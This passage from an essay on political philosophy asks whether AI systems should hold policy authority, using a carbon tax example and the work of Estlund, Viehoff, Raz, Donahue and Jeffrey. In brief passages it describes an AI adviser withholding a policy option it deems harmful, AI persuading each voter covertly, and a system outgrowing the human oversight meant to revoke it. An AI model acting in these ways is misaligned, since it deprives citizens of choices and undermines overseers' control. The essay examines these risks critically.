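| Richer, in cities | 4 million | −$200 | +$600 |
| Rural | 2 million | −$400 | −$500 |
| Average | | $0 | +$100 |

An adviser seeking the highest average income would recommend the income tax cut. But six million households would do better with equal payments than with the tax cut. Either plan would leave six million households with less money than they would have without a carbon tax.

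The main benefit goes to people not included in the table. Suppose that closing old power stations would cost another $5 billion now, and the carbon tax would prevent $20 billion of flood damage in 50 years. If citizens discount future harm by 1 percent a year, that damage counts as $12.2 billion today, more than the cost. At 5 percent, it counts as only $1.7 billion.

Economists had this dispute in 2006 and 2007. Nicholas Stern's review for the British government counted harm to later generations almost as heavily as harm today, while William Nordhaus chose a discount rate closer to what investors earn. When Nordhaus put Stern's discounting into his own climate model, the best carbon tax was about ten times as high. A better climate forecast would not have settled which discount rate was right.

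Citizens would therefore still have to decide how much to give up for people not yet born, whether rural households should pay more because they drive further, and whether a gain in average income makes up for a loss to the poor. Jeffrey discusses a similar tax on air travel and points out that climate scientists are not moral experts. A citizen can accept all their findings and still think hunger is more urgent than climate damage. Pournaras and colleagues add that no established science determines what goal a government should pursue.

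### Can reasonable people still doubt it?

Suppose the system also recommends laws. For 20 years it has published forecasts of their effects, and 980 of the 1,000 testable forecasts came true. Should its recommendations become binding, even if most voters disagree?

Under Estlund's qualified acceptability requirement, citizens' right to reject an AI system's policy advice depends on whether reasonable people could still doubt the system. People can reasonably doubt economists who have often been wrong, but doubting a system that has been right 98 percent of the time is much less reasonable. Jeffrey similarly thinks a government may treat the rejection of climate science as unreasonable.

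Even so, some doubts about its forecasts would remain reasonable. The record covers only policies that somebody tried. If the system forecasts that rent control would halve the number of new flats, and parliament rejects rent control for that reason, nobody finds out whether the forecast was correct. The more closely a government follows the advice, the fewer such forecasts it tests. Companies also replace their models often, and an old model's record doesn't show that a new one with the same name is accurate. A government could partly address these doubts by trying some policies in randomly chosen towns, including a few policies that the system advised against.

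In *Estlund on Epistocracy*, Lippert-Rasmussen objects that this requirement leaves room for some forms of epistocracy. The objection succeeds for forecasts. If all reasonable people agree that the system predicts best, parliament could make its forecasts the official ones for every budget, and Estlund would have no ground for objecting. But the system's forecasting record is not evidence about whether poorer or richer households should gain from a carbon tax, so reasonable people could still reject the system's authority to choose between the two plans.

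*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) explains why more expertise doesn't easily remove this disagreement. People are uncertain about what is right, whether such questions have a single right answer, and how anyone could find it. Nobody can therefore justify an AI system's values simply by proving them correct. Democracy offers a political justification instead, that everyone affected had a say. Steingrüber and Baum don't think this settles the matter, and they suspect some mixture of expert judgment and public participation will work better than either alone.

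Lippert-Rasmussen gives another reason for denying that greater expertise always warrants authority. Which policies are feasible may depend on who chooses them. Suppose people would resist a tax imposed by an AI system, so that the best policy it could carry out is worth 60 points. Voters could carry out policies worth 70 or 90 points, because people cooperate more with laws they had a say in. Even if voters chose the worse of these two policies, the country would do better than under the AI system's best one.

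This is plausible for carbon taxes. France dropped a planned fuel tax rise in 2018 after weeks of protest, even though an elected government had proposed it. But the argument depends on how people react. If citizens came to trust an AI system more than their politicians, they might cooperate more with its laws, and the same argument would then favour the system.

### Knowing whom to obey

Viehoff's point that people must be able to pick out the expert also applies to AI. Suppose a citizen answers 60 percent of policy questions correctly. One AI system answers 95 percent correctly, and another, which looks just as impressive, answers 40 percent correctly. She does better by obeying the system she picks than by using her own judgment only if she has more than a 36 percent chance of picking the more accurate one.

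For forecasts, a public record makes this easy. Everyone can see the same scores, so most people would also pick the same system. Viehoff calls this convergence. Political authority requires it because a country can't have one set of laws if each citizen has a duty to obey a different expert.

Viehoff accepts that experts may have authority over means. If a democracy has given its citizens a duty to limit the spread of a disease, and they can do this best by obeying the government's chief scientist, she may have authority over them. An AI system could have similar authority over how a power company meets an emissions limit set by parliament. Viehoff doesn't consider authority over means a central case of political authority, because political authorities also claim to decide which aims people must pursue.

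People can judge an adviser's advice about values only against their own considered views, but Viehoff notes that this can sometimes be enough. A person who often has to decide quickly may notice that an adviser's answers match what she concludes after thinking for longer. She then has a reason to follow the adviser when time is short. But an AI system that matched each person's considered views would give different people different answers. It might advise a farmer to oppose the carbon tax and his daughter in the city to support it, and the country would still have to vote even though both had good advisers.

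Persuasive AI also makes this test unreliable. If the farmer's daughter comes to agree with the system after talking to it for an hour, the system may have predicted her considered judgment or changed it. Given Hackenburg and colleagues' results, she can't assume that it predicted her judgment.

People could instead obey an official system just because it is official, as a child obeys a parent without checking the parent's competence. Viehoff thinks this would be risky in politics. Those in power benefit from keeping whatever makes people obey, even after competence is lost, and people who never ask about competence won't notice. For example, a supplier might replace an expensive model with a cheaper one under the same official name.

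Under Viehoff's argument, citizens can still give an AI system a job. He distinguishes a duty to obey someone *because* she is an expert from a decision to put an expert in an office that already has authority for other reasons. If parliament lets a system set speed limits, drivers must obey them because parliament has authority, even if the drivers can't tell how good the system is. Viehoff adds that if an office has its authority partly because citizens had an equal say, keeping that equality may matter more than making better decisions.

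### When deciding matters more than being right

The philosopher Joseph Raz thinks an authority is normally legitimate if following its directives helps people act on the reasons they already have better than their own judgment would. Under his independence condition, getting the matter right must also be more important than deciding it for oneself. A man's parents may know better than he does whom he should marry, but they have no authority over the choice because he should make it himself.

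Few political questions are like marriage. If a bridge might collapse, people who drive over it would rather have an engineer judge its safety correctly than get it wrong themselves in a referendum. The condition better fits decisions that express what kind of country people want to live in, such as whether to keep a monarchy or become independent. Someone who voted for Scottish independence in 2014 knowing that it might make her poorer was not making a mistake that a better economic forecast would have corrected.

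A single vote rarely decides anything, so the independence condition gives a citizen a weaker claim than it gives a patient, unless a people also has an interest in deciding things together.

The claim is stronger in a village of 800, where each person has some influence. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, discusses subsidiarity, the principle that authority should lie at the lowest level that can use it effectively. On one version, local self-government is valuable in itself, so a community may keep a decision that a higher authority would make more efficiently. For carbon, this suggests that the national government should set the emissions limit, since mistakes about it hurt people outside the town. The town could then choose between better buses and warmer houses, even if an AI system would have chosen better.

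### A people's own achievements

Donahue (2025) argues in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* that the most popular objections to rule by experts don't apply to an AI system that is more likely to be right than any human or group of humans. His own objection is that rule by experts gives the people as a whole too little opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement, even if individuals could still achieve things in their private lives.

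The campaign against the British slave trade is a good example. About 390,000 people signed petitions against the trade in 1792, and Parliament abolished it in 1807. If an AI ruler had ended the trade in 1787, when the campaign was just beginning, the British could have been glad of the result, but it would not have been their achievement.

The same example shows the main weakness of the argument. British ships carried several hundred thousand Africans into slavery during those 20 years, and none of them had any duty to wait while the British improved themselves. If a people's moral achievement requires the freedom to get things wrong, others may suffer for its mistakes, and the chance to achieve something can't justify that suffering.

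Donahue's objection is stronger against handing over all of politics than against handing over one urgent decision. It also gives no reason to reject advice. If voters pass a carbon tax that costs most of them money, for the sake of people not yet born, they have achieved something even if an AI system worked out all the figures.

AI would not preserve democracy merely by predicting how citizens would vote. Preference predictors estimate what unconscious patients would choose, but citizens can be asked directly. Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution* argues that even if AI could identify citizens' judgments, nothing would ensure that citizens had formed them through informed debate. Collective decisions also make citizens accountable for what they choose.

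### When voters reject good advice

Voters may reject advice that was right, and other people may suffer as a result. Jeffrey cites the 2014 Ebola epidemic in Liberia, when some people kept to burial customs that spread the virus and others preferred traditional healers. Researchers later concluded that this refusal to follow the government's measures was a major obstacle to controlling the disease. Those who caught the virus because of it could fairly complain that someone else's beliefs had endangered them.

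Jeffrey also discusses Hurricane Katrina, which killed more than 1,300 people in the United States in 2005. Critics complained that the head of the federal disaster agency lacked experience and that local politicians declared an emergency too slowly. She imagines merging the agency with the weather service, so that a forecast of disaster would automatically give the merged agency emergency powers.

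An AI flood forecast could do the same, and there is a good case for letting it, because almost everyone wants to avoid drowning, hours matter, and the powers could end when the water goes down. A legislature could set this up in advance and repeal it later, so the system would be democratic by Jeffrey's own definition. She anticipates this reply and says that democrats who make it concede much more to experts than one might expect. That is true, but they keep the power to end the arrangement.

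In her limited epistocracy, every citizen must be able to comply without giving up their reasonable basic commitments. An order to evacuate or pay a fine during an epidemic would fail this test if members of a religious minority felt bound to stay and couldn't afford the fine. For climate policy, an agency might cap each person's yearly emissions and let people choose how to stay below the cap. Citizens could also suggest new ways to offset their emissions.

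This would leave people with more freedom than a single order would, but it would give them no say over the cap. A rural family could choose between driving less and heating less, but someone else would have decided how much it must cut. Other decisions leave no room for individual choice, since a country can't be at war only for those who support the war.

Jeffrey's case is strongest where the forecast is nearly certain, people agree on the aim, and the victims of a mistake had no vote. The carbon tax example meets the first condition and partly meets the third, because future generations can't vote. But citizens disagree about how much they owe those generations. A constitution could require voters to give future people some weight without letting an AI system decide exactly how much today's poor should sacrifice. Voters would then sometimes set the limit too high, and people would suffer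 harm that the system could have prevented.

### Borrowing safeguards from medicine

Citizens who keep the decision still need advice they can use. Like a doctor after *Montgomery*, an AI adviser should disclose what matters to the people deciding. It should report what rural households would lose as well as the average effect, how certain it is, and which options it left out.

In *Machine Advisors*, Špecián (2024) considers using AI to advise elected assemblies and warns that a model's builders influence what it withholds and how it frames its answers. Companies train models to avoid harm as well as to be helpful, so a model may refuse to give information that its user wants. If an AI adviser left "no carbon tax" off a list of policy options because it considered that option harmful, it would be withholding a choice for much the same reason as Nadine Montgomery's obstetrician did.

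Disclosure is harder in politics because different things matter to different people, and a summary for the whole country can't cover them all. AI has an advantage over human experts here because, as Špecián notes, it can answer many people at once and explain technical findings in ordinary language. A fisherman could ask what the tax would do to the price of diesel, and a tenant could ask about her heating bill.

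Second opinions from AI are also cheap, and Špecián suggests asking several models trained in different ways, having them argue with each other, and publishing dissenting opinions alongside the main advice. Models' mistakes are related, however, so they are wrong together more often than they would be by chance. If three models each made mistakes 10 percent of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, at least two would be wrong together only 2.8 percent of the time. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

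The same problem weakens Špecián's hope that voting will cancel out the errors that remain after debate. Voting can do this if members of parliament receive different bad advice. If 400 members consult the same model, a single mistake can mislead most of them. Parliament therefore needs some advisers who don't rely on AI, and it shouldn't treat agreement among models as strong evidence about values, since the models may have learned the same outlook from similar training.

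Limits on steering people's decisions matter more for an AI adviser than for a doctor. A doctor may argue hard for an operation, but her patient knows who is trying to persuade him. An AI system could give each of 30 million voters a different argument, chosen to persuade that voter and seen by nobody else. An official adviser should give everyone the same forecasts, keep a public record of its answers with personal details removed, and stay out of campaigns, leaving persuasion to the parties.

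Fulay and colleagues' display is a milder form of influence, and it would probably still work if people knew its purpose. But it made people more willing to accept a decision they disliked, and a government could use it after an unfair vote as easily as after a fair one. A rise in *perceived* legitimacy therefore doesn't show that the losers were right to accept the result.

The last safeguard is the power to revoke a delegation. Legislatures can safely delegate to central banks and regulators partly because they can monitor these bodies, judge their performance and end the arrangement. Rost argues that this oversight could fail if an AI system became far more capable than the people supervising it, because it would understand them much better than they understood it. He thinks identifiable human institutions must be able to overrule or dissolve the arrangement without needing abilities greater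 than their own. He also doubts that better institutional design alone could keep people free from domination by such a system, however kindly it treated them.

A delegation of power to a less capable system could expire after four years unless parliament renewed it, and the system should have no part in running elections or deciding whether to renew its own powers. A named minister should answer for its mistakes, as Rama does for Diella, because nobody can sue or dismiss software as they can a doctor.

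Officials would also need to keep making some decisions without AI, or they would lose the skill to judge its work. Suppose a government makes 1,000 decisions a year, and the AI would get 95 percent of them right while officials alone would get 80 percent right. If officials make 100 of those decisions without help, the government can expect about 15 extra mistakes a year. It could limit the damage by choosing decisions where mistakes are easy to reverse, such as bus timetables, but officials would also need some practice on harder ones.
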